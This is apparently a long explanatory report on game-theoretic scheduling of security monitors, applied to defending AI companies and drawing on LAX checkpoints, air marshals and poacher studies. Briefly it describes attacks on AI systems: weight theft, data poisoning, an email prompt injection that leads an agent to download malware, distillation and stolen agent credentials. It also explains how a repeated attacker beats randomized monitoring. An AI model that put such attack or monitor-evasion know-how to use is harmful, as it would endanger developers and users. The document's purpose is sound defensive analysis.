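# Mixed Nash Equilibria and the Defence of Deployed AI Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats

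## The game, its equilibrium and the assumptions behind it

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards or monitors to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses what to attack. Since the late 2000s researchers have used such models to place police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and to assign air marshals to flights. Researchers usually advise the defender to randomise what gets protected each day, using probabilities that a computer calculates from what each target is worth to each side.

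Companies that run AI systems also lack the resources to watch every server and every employee with equal care, and some of their attackers work for governments. A method for scheduling bomb-sniffing dogs might also work for scheduling an AI company's monitors, but that depends on who the attackers are and on the mathematical assumptions made about them.

### The attacker and the targets

Security agencies call the most capable kind of intruder an advanced persistent threat, or APT. The glossary entry *advanced persistent threat*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an adversary with great expertise and resources who can attack by several routes, including hacking, physical access and deception. Such an adversary typically wants a foothold inside an organisation's computers, from which it can steal information, disrupt something important, or wait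 until it has a reason to do either. It keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defender's efforts to resist.

An advanced persistent threat (APT) here means a skilled and well-resourced attacker, often state-backed, who enters a system in stages and stays hidden for a long time. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024), a survey of 80 papers, describes how these attacks usually unfold. The attacker gets into one computer, spreads through the network, gaining greater privileges as needed, and only at the end takes data or delivers a harmful program. Through most of this, the defender may not know which machines the attacker controls.

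Such an attacker would most obviously want the weights of a deployed AI model, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine what it can do. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND, a US research organisation, described them in 2024 as "the crown jewels of an AI developer's work". Its study found 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the study. The study also defined five levels of security to match attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to state operations. By December 2026, security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, at or below level 3, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Defences at that level may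 stop criminals but could fall short against government-backed hackers.

A security game needs targets in identifiable places that a defender can guard. Model weights sit on servers that can be counted, but the know-how behind them is harder to locate. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that research techniques are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation.

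An attacker may also prefer to change a system rather than copy it. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data, which can degrade or bias the model's decisions. Six national cyber agencies discuss this technique in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guide covers the risks of AI agents, which plan and act through software tools with little human supervision. It also covers attacks on the behaviour of a finished system. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker might hide instructions in an email that make an agent reading the mailbox download malware.

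A model's behaviour is also worth copying, and an attacker can copy it without breaking in. The attacker sends the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, a method called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of doing this. According to the agencies, the companies have collected billions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, over millions of exchanges since late 2024.

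Attackers can also steal the secret keys or tokens that an agent uses to prove its identity to other software, and then act under that trusted identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent whose owner has, for convenience, given it access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, then rewrites contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a legitimate agent appears to have taken every action.

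### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

To model this as a game, the modeller gives each player a payoff for every outcome, a number that expresses how good or bad the outcome is for that player. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) assigns four payoffs to every target. Two are the defender's payoffs if the target is attacked while guarded or while unguarded, and the other two are the attacker's payoffs in the same cases. The model requires only that guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

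A pure strategy is one fixed choice, such as always guarding the same door. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with stated probabilities. For the defender, the mixed strategy boils down to a coverage probability for each target, the chance that a guard is there when the attack comes. Write *c* for the coverage probability of a target and *a* for the probability that the attacker strikes it. The defender's expected payoff is then the sum, over all targets, of

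*a* × [*c* × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if unguarded)].

The attacker's expected payoff has the same form with the attacker's numbers in it.

A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player could gain by changing alone. It is a mixed equilibrium if at least one player randomises.

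Nash equilibrium suits players who choose without seeing each other's strategy. But a patient attacker can watch guards who go out every week and work out how likely they are to be in each place. Researchers usually model this with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker best-responds to it. The attacker knows the probabilities but not where the guard is on a given day.

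It may sound like a handicap to go first and be seen, but it can pay. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a small game between a player Row, who picks *a* or *b*, and a player Column, who picks *c* or *d*:

| | Column plays *c* | Column plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays *a* | Row 1, Column 1 | Row 3, Column 0 |
| Row plays *b* | Row 0, Column 0 | Row 2, Column 1 |

If they move at the same time, Row does better with *a* whatever Column does. Column knows this and plays *c*, so Row gets 1. Suppose instead that Row, the leader, publicly commits to choosing between *a* and *b* by tossing a fair coin. Column then has the same expected payoff from *c* and *d*, and if Column chooses *d*, Row averages 2.5. The usual definition assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. That assumption is harmless here because Row could play *b* slightly more often and make *d* strictly better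 for Column.

The two kinds of equilibrium also depend on the players knowing different things. To compute a Stackelberg strategy, the defender must know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only needs to have observed the defender. In the Nash version, the attacker does not observe the defender and has to reason from the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues find harder to justify in practice.

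The defender often does not need to find out whether an attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, any Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. This holds if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, which is trivially true when each guard covers one target at a time. The result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and it failed fairly often in the paper's experiments with such attackers.

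### The two-asset example

Suppose an AI company has a single monitor and two assets to watch. One is the store that holds the model's weights. If the attacker strikes it while the monitor is elsewhere, the company loses 6. The other is the gateway through which the company's agents reach outside tools, with their credentials, and an unguarded attack there costs 3. An attack on a guarded asset costs nothing. The units are arbitrary. Suppose also that the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. These are the company's losses:

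| | Attacker strikes the store | Attacker strikes the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor guards the store | 0 | 3 |
| Monitor guards the gateway | 6 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the monitor always guards the store, the attacker goes to the gateway. The company would then do better to move the monitor to the gateway, but that would send the attacker back to the store, and the cycle would repeat. If the company must make a fixed choice and the attacker will discover it, the company's best choice is to guard the store and accept a loss of 3.

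Now let the monitor guard the store with probability *p* and the gateway the rest of the time. An attack on the store finds it unguarded with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs 6(1 − *p*) on average. An attack on the gateway costs 3*p*. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the company wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible. Raising *p* makes the store safer and the gateway more exposed, and the best point is where they meet:

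6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

Either attack then causes an expected loss of 2, compared with 3 under the best fixed choice. Randomising cuts the company's expected loss by a third without requiring it to buy a second monitor.

How much randomising reduces the company's loss depends on the odds, however. A company that tosses a fair coin every morning is perfectly unpredictable, but an attacker who goes for the store still causes an expected loss of 6 × 1/2 = 3, which is no better than the fixed choice. With *p* = 0.9 the store is nearly safe, but attacks on the gateway cause an expected loss of 2.7.

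The attacker also mixes, striking the store with probability *q*. The company's expected loss is then 3(1 − *q*) if the monitor is at the store and 6*q* if it is at the gateway. The attacker wants to make the smaller of these losses as large as possible, which happens at *q* = 1/3, where both equal 2. The attacker therefore strikes the store only one time in three. The store is the more valuable asset, but it is also the better guarded. If the attacker struck it more often, the company would do better to leave the monitor there permanently.

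Guarding the store with probability 2/3 and striking it with probability 1/3 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. Korzhyk and colleagues prove uniqueness, under mild conditions that hold here, for games in which any guard can cover any single target, and they give formulas for the equilibrium. If a guarded attack is worth nothing and the attacker's expected payoff in equilibrium is *v*, the defender covers a target worth *u* with probability (*u* − *v*)/*u*. Here *v* = 2, so the probability is (6 − 2)/6 = 2/3 at the store and (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3 at the gateway. The attacker's probabilities are inversely proportional to what the guard saves at each target, so the attacker strikes the store and the gateway in the ratio 1/6 to 1/3, or one to two.

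The formulas also cover assets that should not be guarded at all. If the company had a third asset worth 1, the monitor should never visit it, because an attacker can already expect 2 from attacking the store or the gateway.

In larger games a computer may find only an approximate equilibrium. Researchers measure how far off it is by its exploitability, the most that any player could gain by deviating from it. An exact equilibrium has an exploitability of zero. If the proposed equilibrium in the example had both sides toss fair coins, the average loss would be 2.25. The attacker could raise it to 3 by always striking the store, and the company could lower it to 1.5 by always guarding the store. Either player would gain 0.75, so the exploitability is 0.75.

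### What the minimax theorem guarantees

The company looked for the mix that minimises its worst expected loss, while the attacker looked for the mix that maximises the least expected loss it can inflict. Both calculations gave 2. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, these two numbers are equal in any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many moves, provided that the players may randomise. The common number is called the value of the game. Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium also give the same answer in such games, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, so the company could publish the probability 2/3 without increasing its expected loss.

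A company that plays its equilibrium mix loses, on average, at most the value of the game against any attacker who uses the moves in the model. This holds whether the attacker is a skilled strategist or is working from outdated information, so the company does not need to predict how the attacker will reason. In the two-asset example, every attack causes an average loss of exactly 2.

The promise is a ceiling on the company's average loss. No single attack in the example causes a loss of exactly 2. A strike on the store causes no loss with probability 2/3 and a loss of 6 with probability 1/3. Against an attacker who always goes for the store out of habit, the company could cut its loss to zero by keeping the monitor there. The equilibrium mix still loses 2 on average to that attacker, but it protects the company if the habit changes.

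Much of this no longer holds when the game is general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues say that none of the security games in use is zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack, or about publicity, which may matter little to the defender. The same is surely true of AI. A government that steals a model's weights gains a model, while the developer loses a commercial lead, and there is no reason for the two to be worth the same.

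One of their examples shows what goes wrong. There are three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 at any unguarded target and nothing at a guarded one. The defender gains 1 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 at target 2 and 3 at target 3, and nothing for a miss. In equilibrium the guard covers each target a third of the time, so the defender gains 1 on average if the attacker picks target 3, but only 1/3 if the attacker picks target 1. The attacker does equally well either way, so the attacker's own interest doesn't determine which of these the defender gets.

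The Stackelberg solution assumes the better outcome, which the defender can try to bring about by guarding target 3 very slightly less than the others. This works if the defender has the attacker's payoffs right and the attacker notices the difference and acts on it. A defender who doesn't want to rely on this can cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which gives an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target is attacked. In a zero-sum game this cautious mix would also be the equilibrium mix, but here the two differ, and a defender who plays the equilibrium relies on predicting the attacker's choice.

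A weaker guarantee still holds. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a general-sum security game the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best possible payoff. The defender can therefore still cap what the attacker gains, as long as the model has the attacker's payoffs right. But a company mostly wants to know what it will lose, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

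### Six assumptions

The advice to guard the store two times in three depends on six assumptions. This report will test them against nine cases, from airport checkpoints to the safeguards on language models.

1. *Known moves*: the defender has listed every attack that the attacker could make.
2. *Known payoffs*: the defender knows what each outcome is worth, to itself and, in a general-sum game, to the attacker.
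3. *A best-responding attacker*: the attacker works out which attack does best against the defender's strategy and carries it out.
4. *A secret draw*: the attacker may know the probabilities but cannot see which asset the monitor is guarding when the attack begins.
5. *A single attempt*: the attacker strikes once, and a failed attack ends the game.
6. *A recoverable loss*: the defender can absorb a bad outcome and carry on, so that the average loss is a sensible thing to minimise.

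A zero-sum game can do without the third of these, as the minimax theorem shows, while a general-sum game leans on it heavily.

Most of these assumptions are standard in the field. Korzhyk and colleagues treat both sides' payoffs as common knowledge in their basic model, which they call "at best an approximation of the truth", and they have the attacker respond optimally and strike exactly one target. Collins and colleagues found that in the models they surveyed, 26 of them about APTs, players often know each other's possible moves and payoffs. In many, the players can also see the current state of the network, such as which computers the attacker has taken over. Collins and colleagues doubt that a real defender would often know an attacker's objectives, and they suspect this is part of why, as far as they can tell, security practitioners scarcely use game theory. They also looked for a model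 that spelled out everything its players were supposed to know, and did not find one.

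## Airport checkpoints, air marshals and Coast Guard patrols

Before 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) opened each vehicle checkpoint every other day. Anyone planning an attack could have watched the roads for a few days and worked out when to drive in. LAX was the fifth busiest airport in the United States, and the authorities had already arrested several people for plotting to attack it.

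In August 2007 the police began a trial of ARMOR, a program developed mainly at the University of Southern California, which solves a Stackelberg game and turns the solution into a schedule. From November it also assigned dogs to the terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, give two reasons for not just asking officers to vary their routine. People tend to fall into patterns when they try to be random. Spreading checkpoints evenly across the roads would also be wrong, because an attack by one road may do far more damage than an attack by another.

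### How ARMOR made a schedule

The program started from a list of targets. Six roads lead into the airport, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, and the dogs had seven terminals to patrol. In the checkpoint game, the police chose which roads would get the checkpoints available in each time slot, and the attacker chose one road or chose not to attack. Two checkpoints can be placed on six roads in only 15 ways. The largest game in the early deployment, which covered the dog patrols, had 784 options for the police and eight for each attacker.

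ARMOR then needed a payoff for the police and one for the attacker for each combination of checkpoints and each road the attacker might use. Pita and colleagues based these payoffs on the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, the damage an attack by that road could do, and the attacker's capability, drawing on what the police could tell them. Heavy traffic made a catch less likely. The game was general-sum because even a captured attacker might gain from the publicity.

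The police didn't know who would attack, so ARMOR allowed for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and prior probability. The police might put a 20% chance on a well-financed group and 80% on an amateur. They wanted four types of attacker for the dog patrols.

The program then looked for the best mix. Write *x*(*i*) for the probability that the police choose combination *i*, and *p*(*t*) for the prior probability of attacker type *t*. If type *t* attacks road *j*(*t*), the police expect

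the sum over types of *p*(*t*) × [the sum over combinations of *x*(*i*) × (police payoff when *i* meets an attack on *j*(*t*))].

ARMOR maximised this, subject to the condition that *j*(*t*) is the best attack for type *t* against the mix *x*. This condition makes the problem hard, because a small change in the mix can make an attacker switch roads. An older method merges all the types into a single attacker with a plan for every type. Four types with eight options each give 8⁴ = 4,096 such plans. ARMOR's algorithm handled the types separately, so it had to consider only 4 × 8 = 32 options. It solved the dog game with four types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not solve it with more than two types in 20 minutes.

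Finally, the computer drew a schedule from the mix. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, where an attack by road C would do little harm. The best mix might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. For each slot, the computer would pick one of these pairs at random with those probabilities, so A and B would each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and C 30% of the time.

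Officers could overrule the draw, since they might have intelligence that the program lacked, but frequent overrides weaken the defence. If an officer always forbids a checkpoint on C, all the probability shifts to A and B, and C is left permanently open. ARMOR warned officers when their overrides badly distorted the mix, but it did not stop them.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, began piloting a similar system called IRIS in October 2009. The Coast Guard followed with PROTECT, which schedules boat patrols in the port of Boston. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that the Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success. PROTECT dropped the assumption that the attacker always finds the best response.

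A checkpoint covers one road, whereas an air marshal covers both an outbound and a return flight, and a patrol boat passes several docks on one trip. This difference matters a good deal for the theory.

### If the attacker may not be watching

ARMOR assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities, which are hard to learn by watching. Pita and colleagues recorded how often the police used five checkpoints during the same shift in two successive weeks. Checkpoint 4 went unused in the first week and accounted for 14% of the total in the second. The percentages are consistent with a total of 21 checkpoints a week. An attacker who watched only the first week might have concluded that checkpoint 4 was never used. Undercover marshals are even harder to count, and some attackers may not watch at all.

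Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender doesn't have to choose between a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.

Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the defender commits to a mix that leaves the attacker with a higher expected payoff than necessary. The defender can then guard all of the attacker's favourite targets slightly more while keeping them the favourites. The attacker still picks one of them, and the defender now does better at every one, so the original mix wasn't the best commitment. The best commitment must therefore hold the attacker to the lowest possible payoff, and the strategies that do this are exactly the defender's Nash strategies. The subset condition matters because the defender has to adjust coverage one target at a time.

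Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the equilibria of a security game with a single attack are interchangeable, which means that any equilibrium strategy of the defender, paired with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker, is again an equilibrium. The defender therefore doesn't have to worry about picking the wrong Nash strategy. Many games lack this property. For example, two drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. In the security game, the attacker's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The defender's payoff may vary with the attacker's choice of equilibrium strategy, but the defender cannot improve it by switching to another equilibrium strategy.

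The LAX checkpoints meet the subset condition because each covers a single road. But the proof assumes one type of attacker, so it applies to a simplified version of ARMOR.

Air marshals don't meet the condition. A marshal could in principle sit out one leg of a tour as an ordinary passenger, but would then have to do nothing during a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe it. One of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples shows the consequence. In terms of flights, one marshal can take either a tour made up of flights 1 and 2 or a tour made up of flights 3 and 4. The payoffs are:

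| | Defender, guarded / unguarded | Attacker, guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| Flight 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| Flights 3 and 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

If the marshal takes the first tour with probability *p*, the attacker expects 5 − 3*p* from flight 1 and 4 − *p* from flight 2. These are equal at *p* = 1/2. The defender strongly prefers an attack on flight 1, so against an attacker who is watching, the marshal should take the first tour only half the time. This keeps flight 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender gets 9.5. The other half of the time, the marshal guards flights that nobody would ever attack. Guarding them is pointless if the attacker isn't watching, so the marshal should then always take the first tour. The attacker chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

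Such cases seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated thousands of random games with ten targets and tours of two or three targets. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and in none once the defender had enough tours to choose from.

They were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even if each guard covered only one target. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, there is one guard for three targets, and the attacker strikes two of them. If target 1 is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, while the attacker gains 3 or 1. For each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2 if it is attacked unguarded, and neither gains or loses anything if it is guarded.

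A guard at target 1 reduces the loss by only 1 if the attacker strikes there, but may deter the attacker from doing so. If the attacker is watching, the guard should therefore spend two-thirds of the time at target 1. The attacker then strikes targets 2 and 3, and the defender expects to lose 5. If the attacker is not watching, the guard has no deterrent effect. In equilibrium the guard ignores target 1 and splits the time equally between targets 2 and 3, while the attacker always strikes target 1 and picks one of the other two at random. The expected loss is 12.5.

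A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can compare the losses from guessing wrong. Playing the Stackelberg mix against an attacker who isn't watching raises the loss from 12.5 to about 12.8, while playing the Nash mix against one who is watching raises it from 5 to 12.5. Assuming surveillance is much safer in this example, though Korzhyk and colleagues leave the general question open.

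### Ties that the defender cannot break

The optimal mix usually leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets. In the previous section's examples, the defender could break the tie in its own favour by shifting the probabilities slightly. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that this may be impossible when one patrol covers several targets.

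In one example, a single guard either walks a route past targets 1, 2 and 3 or stands at target 4. At the first three targets, a successful attacker gains 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and a captured one loses the same amount. At target 2, the defender gains 100 from a capture and loses nothing from a successful attack. If the guard walks the route half the time, the attacker expects zero from each of the first three targets and less from the fourth. The Stackelberg solution assumes that the attacker chooses target 2, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 50.

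But the defender can't induce that attack. If the guard walks the route slightly less often, the attacker expects to gain from an attack and prefers target 3, where the stakes are highest. If the guard walks it slightly more often, the attacker expects to lose and prefers target 1, where the stakes are lowest. Target 2 is never the attacker's only best choice. In either case, the defender's payoff in the example is about zero. Guo and colleagues instead propose optimising only over attacks that the defender can induce. In this example, the guard would walk the route just over 9/14 of the time, which draws the attacker to target 4 and gives the defender about 8.8.

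They also tested random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. Depending on the setting, the standard solution overstated what it could achieve in 18% to 38% of games, and a better strategy existed in 4% to 14%. The problem does not arise at LAX, where each checkpoint covers one road, but it can affect air marshals and patrol boats. An agency that relies on the overstated result may also hire too few guards.

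### Defenders who do not coordinate

In the examples so far, a single agency has controlled all the guards. At the port of New York, however, the Coast Guard and several police departments each schedule their own boats. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues worked out how much protection can be lost when agencies schedule their patrols separately.

Two agencies with one boat each must protect three equally valuable targets. The first can guard target 1 or 2, and the second can guard target 2 or 3. If they draw a joint schedule, they can rotate among the three possible pairs and guard each target two-thirds of the time. If they draw separately, both boats will sometimes turn up at target 2. If each agency guards the target that only it can reach with probability *q*, target 2 is unguarded with probability *q*², so its coverage is 1 − *q*². Setting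 this equal to *q* gives the highest coverage they can guarantee for every target, about 0.618.

This loss is modest. Jiang and colleagues prove that when targets are equally valuable, coordinated agencies do at most 1.58 times as well as agencies that draw separately. There is no limit when targets differ in value, or when each agency plans without allowing for those that will plan after it, even if the targets are equally valuable.

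On a map of Boston's port with two boats and randomly chosen payoffs, coordination hardly mattered when the targets were similar, but it mattered more when a few targets that both boats could reach were especially attractive to the attacker. In those cases, the agencies lost up to about 30% of the achievable payoff, measured from the worst possible outcome, when they made their random draws separately. They lost up to 70% when they planned one after the other in the worse order.

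An AI company and the cloud provider that hosts its servers could have the same problem if each scheduled its own monitoring. Drawing a joint schedule would help, but more people would then know in advance where the monitors will be.

### Did the schedules work?

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a uniform schedule, which gives every option the same probability. With one checkpoint and a 90% chance that the attacker belonged to the second of two types, ARMOR's schedule scored −1.72 and the uniform schedule scored −2.11. On a Friday, ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37 with three dogs, while the uniform schedule scored −1.47 with six.

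The scores use the same payoffs that ARMOR optimises and assume attackers who respond exactly as ARMOR expects, so they don't establish that ARMOR halves the number of dogs an airport needs. With equal numbers of dogs or checkpoints, an optimal mix can't lose a comparison like that. The comparison does show how much the weights matter if the model is right, much as the fair coin in the two-asset example lost 3 where the equilibrium mix lost 2. It also leaves out the alternating checkpoints that the police had really been using, which an attacker who understood the pattern could have beaten every time by waiting a day.

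Pita and colleagues also varied the prior probabilities of the two attacker types. ARMOR's mix barely changed as long as each type had at least a 10% chance, so the police didn't need precise priors. The test did not cover errors in the payoffs.

The evidence from the field is thinner. The police liked the system, and it saved them the work of drawing up schedules. Officers made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. This was not a controlled experiment, as Pita and colleagues point out, so the old checkpoints might have caught the same cars.

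The most impressive numbers come from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California funded by the Department of Homeland Security. In a retrospective study, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, compared what the three systems cost with what they were worth, in 2017 dollars:

| System | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
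|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.75 million | $530 million | $304 |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | $51 |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | $28 |

Von Winterfeldt and colleagues classify ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving and PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability, so these benefits are not a count of attacks prevented. They describe such analyses as accurate to an order of magnitude, and they found it hard to establish how well an agency had performed before it adopted a new tool.

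Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, studied the airport patrols and the air marshals. They found that a relative improvement in security can be valued without knowing the absolute level of security, "given the rationality assumption". This presumably means assuming that the agency was already spending sensibly, so its budget roughly reflects what its protection is worth. If so, a schedule that makes marshals 10% more effective is worth about as much as 10% more marshals, and even a small improvement to an expensive programme looks very valuable. But if the air marshals are not worth their budget, as some risk analysts have argued, most of IRIS's $530 million value disappears. Farrow and von Winterfeldt also report large uncertainties about how far the systems reduced risk, which they try to bound by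 varying the inputs.

The figures should be discounted further because CREATE had funded the research behind ARMOR, as Pita and colleagues acknowledge, and so was judging its own investment. Benefits also exceeded costs in all 25 of the projects that CREATE evaluated, which suggests that the selection favoured successful projects. At these costs the systems probably paid for themselves, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

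### What a quiet airport can prove

Attacks are too rare for a count before and after ARMOR's introduction to show whether it works. Suppose that without ARMOR a serious attack on the airport would come once every 20 years on average. The probability of ten years without an attack would be about 61% if ARMOR did nothing and 78% if it halved the rate of attacks. A decade without an attack would therefore favour the second possibility over the first by only 1.3 to 1.

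A reduction in the chance of an attack could be too small to detect and still be worth a lot of money. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues put the economic loss from the 2001 World Trade Center attacks at about $150 billion, most of it from the fall in air travel and tourism over the following two years. Lowering the chance of one such attack by about a third of a percentage point would account for IRIS's entire estimated net benefit. No one could confirm or rule out a change of that size from the record of attacks.

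Deterrence is also hard to measure, because an attacker who gives up usually leaves no trace. If an attacker sees the checkpoints and chooses a shopping centre instead, the airport's record improves but the city is no safer. Mock attackers can help find patterns in a schedule that real attackers might exploit, but they can't show how many real attackers are looking for such patterns or what those attackers would do if they found none.

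### Why the setting suited the method

The case for these schedules therefore depends mostly on whether the model fits, and it fits an airport unusually well. The police could list the roads and terminals, and even in ARMOR's largest game each attacker had only eight options. An attacker who thought of a new kind of bomb would still have to bring it in by one of the same roads.

The value of a target, such as a terminal, also changed little from month to month, so the police could estimate payoffs once and then adjust them for traffic and passenger numbers. They could easily keep each random draw secret, since nobody outside the police needed to know where the checkpoints would be until officers set them up. The model ignores the possibility that a driver might spot a checkpoint early enough to turn round, but such a driver would have little time to find another way in.

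Perhaps the most helpful feature of these settings was that an attacker who failed usually could not try again. If the police find a bomb in someone's car, that person cannot try another road the next day. A hacker caught by a monitor may lose only a stolen password. In the two-asset example, the monitor leaves the weights store unguarded one night in three. An intruder who can try the store every night, without penalty when the monitor is there, has an 87% chance of finding it unguarded within five nights.

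## Poachers and laboratory attackers who do not best-respond

ARMOR's schedules are optimal against an attacker who best-responds. Within a few years of the first schedules at LAX, members of the research group behind ARMOR were testing whether people best-respond.

### Eight doors and three guards

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, recruited 218 people, most of them engineering students, to play a total of 2,960 games. In each game, pirates guarded three of eight doors and the player chose one door to open. The screen showed what the player would win at an unguarded door and lose at a guarded one, along with the pirates' payoffs. Players started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Some players saw the exact probability of a guard at each door, while others saw only 20 past guard placements, five or none.

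The researchers compared several ways of placing the pirates who guard the doors, including ARMOR's own algorithm and maximin, which makes the defender's worst expected payoff across the doors as high as possible. They also tested a new algorithm, COBRA, which allows for people who don't choose their best option. It treats any door within 2.5 points of the attacker's best as a possible choice, and prepares for whichever of these would hurt the defender most. It can also allow for people who have seen little of the pirates' placement and assume that every door is equally well guarded.

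With the first set of payoffs and the exact probabilities on the screen, ARMOR's algorithm should have earned the defender 0.39 per game. It averaged −2.19, which was worse than even maximin, while one version of COBRA averaged −0.33. Only one player in eight chose a door worth 0.39 or more to the defender.

Some of the other players may have been perfectly rational, because the 0.39 assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Pita and colleagues also designed three of their four sets of payoffs so that small departures from the predicted choice would substantially reduce the defender's payoff. In the set where departures reduced it least, ARMOR's algorithm beat every other method in the original comparison when players knew the probabilities. The fourth set was zero-sum, so an attacker's mistakes could only help the defender.

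### Quantal response

COBRA guards against mistakes without predicting which ones people will make. Quantal response, a model that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995, does predict them. It assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Write *U*(*i*) for the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*. The probability of an attack on that target is then

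exp(λ × *U*(*i*)) ÷ [the sum over all targets *k* of exp(λ × *U*(*k*))].

The number λ measures how rational the attacker is. If λ is zero, the attacker picks a target at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to a best response.

Suppose the company in the two-asset example tosses a fair coin to place its monitor. The attacker then expects 3 from the store and 1.5 from the gateway. A best-responding attacker always strikes the store. An attacker with λ = 0.55 gives the store a weight of exp(0.55 × 3) ≈ 5.2 and the gateway a weight of exp(0.55 × 1.5) ≈ 2.3, and so strikes the store about 70% of the time.

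Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, got the value 0.55 by fitting the model to people's choices in a similar game with eight gates. They then tested it on new players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. At least 80 people played each of 70 games. Players did not pick the target with the highest expected payoff in about two-thirds of their choices. Defences based on quantal response earned significantly more than ARMOR's algorithm with six of the seven sets of payoffs, and significantly more than maximin with all seven.

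People also attacked targets that looked safe to leave unguarded. In one game, COBRA and a similar method gave a target almost no protection because an attacker could win only 1 there and risked losing 10. About a tenth of the players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 whenever they found it unguarded.

But quantal response did not predict people's choices very accurately. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) tested it on 100 new sets of payoffs, and in 83 of them the players' choices differed significantly from the prediction. Fitting λ separately to 15 of these sets gave values from 0.01 to 1.39, and the predictions still failed in all 15.

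Pita and colleagues proposed a method called MATCH, which requires only that when an attacker departs from the best choice, the defender loses no more than the attacker does. It doesn't try to predict the attacker's mistakes. The defender earned significantly more with MATCH than with the quantal-response defence for 42 of the 100 sets of payoffs, and significantly less for six.

### A simpler rule of thumb

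The trouble may have been the expected payoff in the formula. To calculate it, a player has to multiply probabilities by rewards and penalties at eight gates. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced it with a weighted sum:

*w*₁ × (probability of a guard) + *w*₂ × (reward if unguarded) + *w*₃ × (penalty if guarded).

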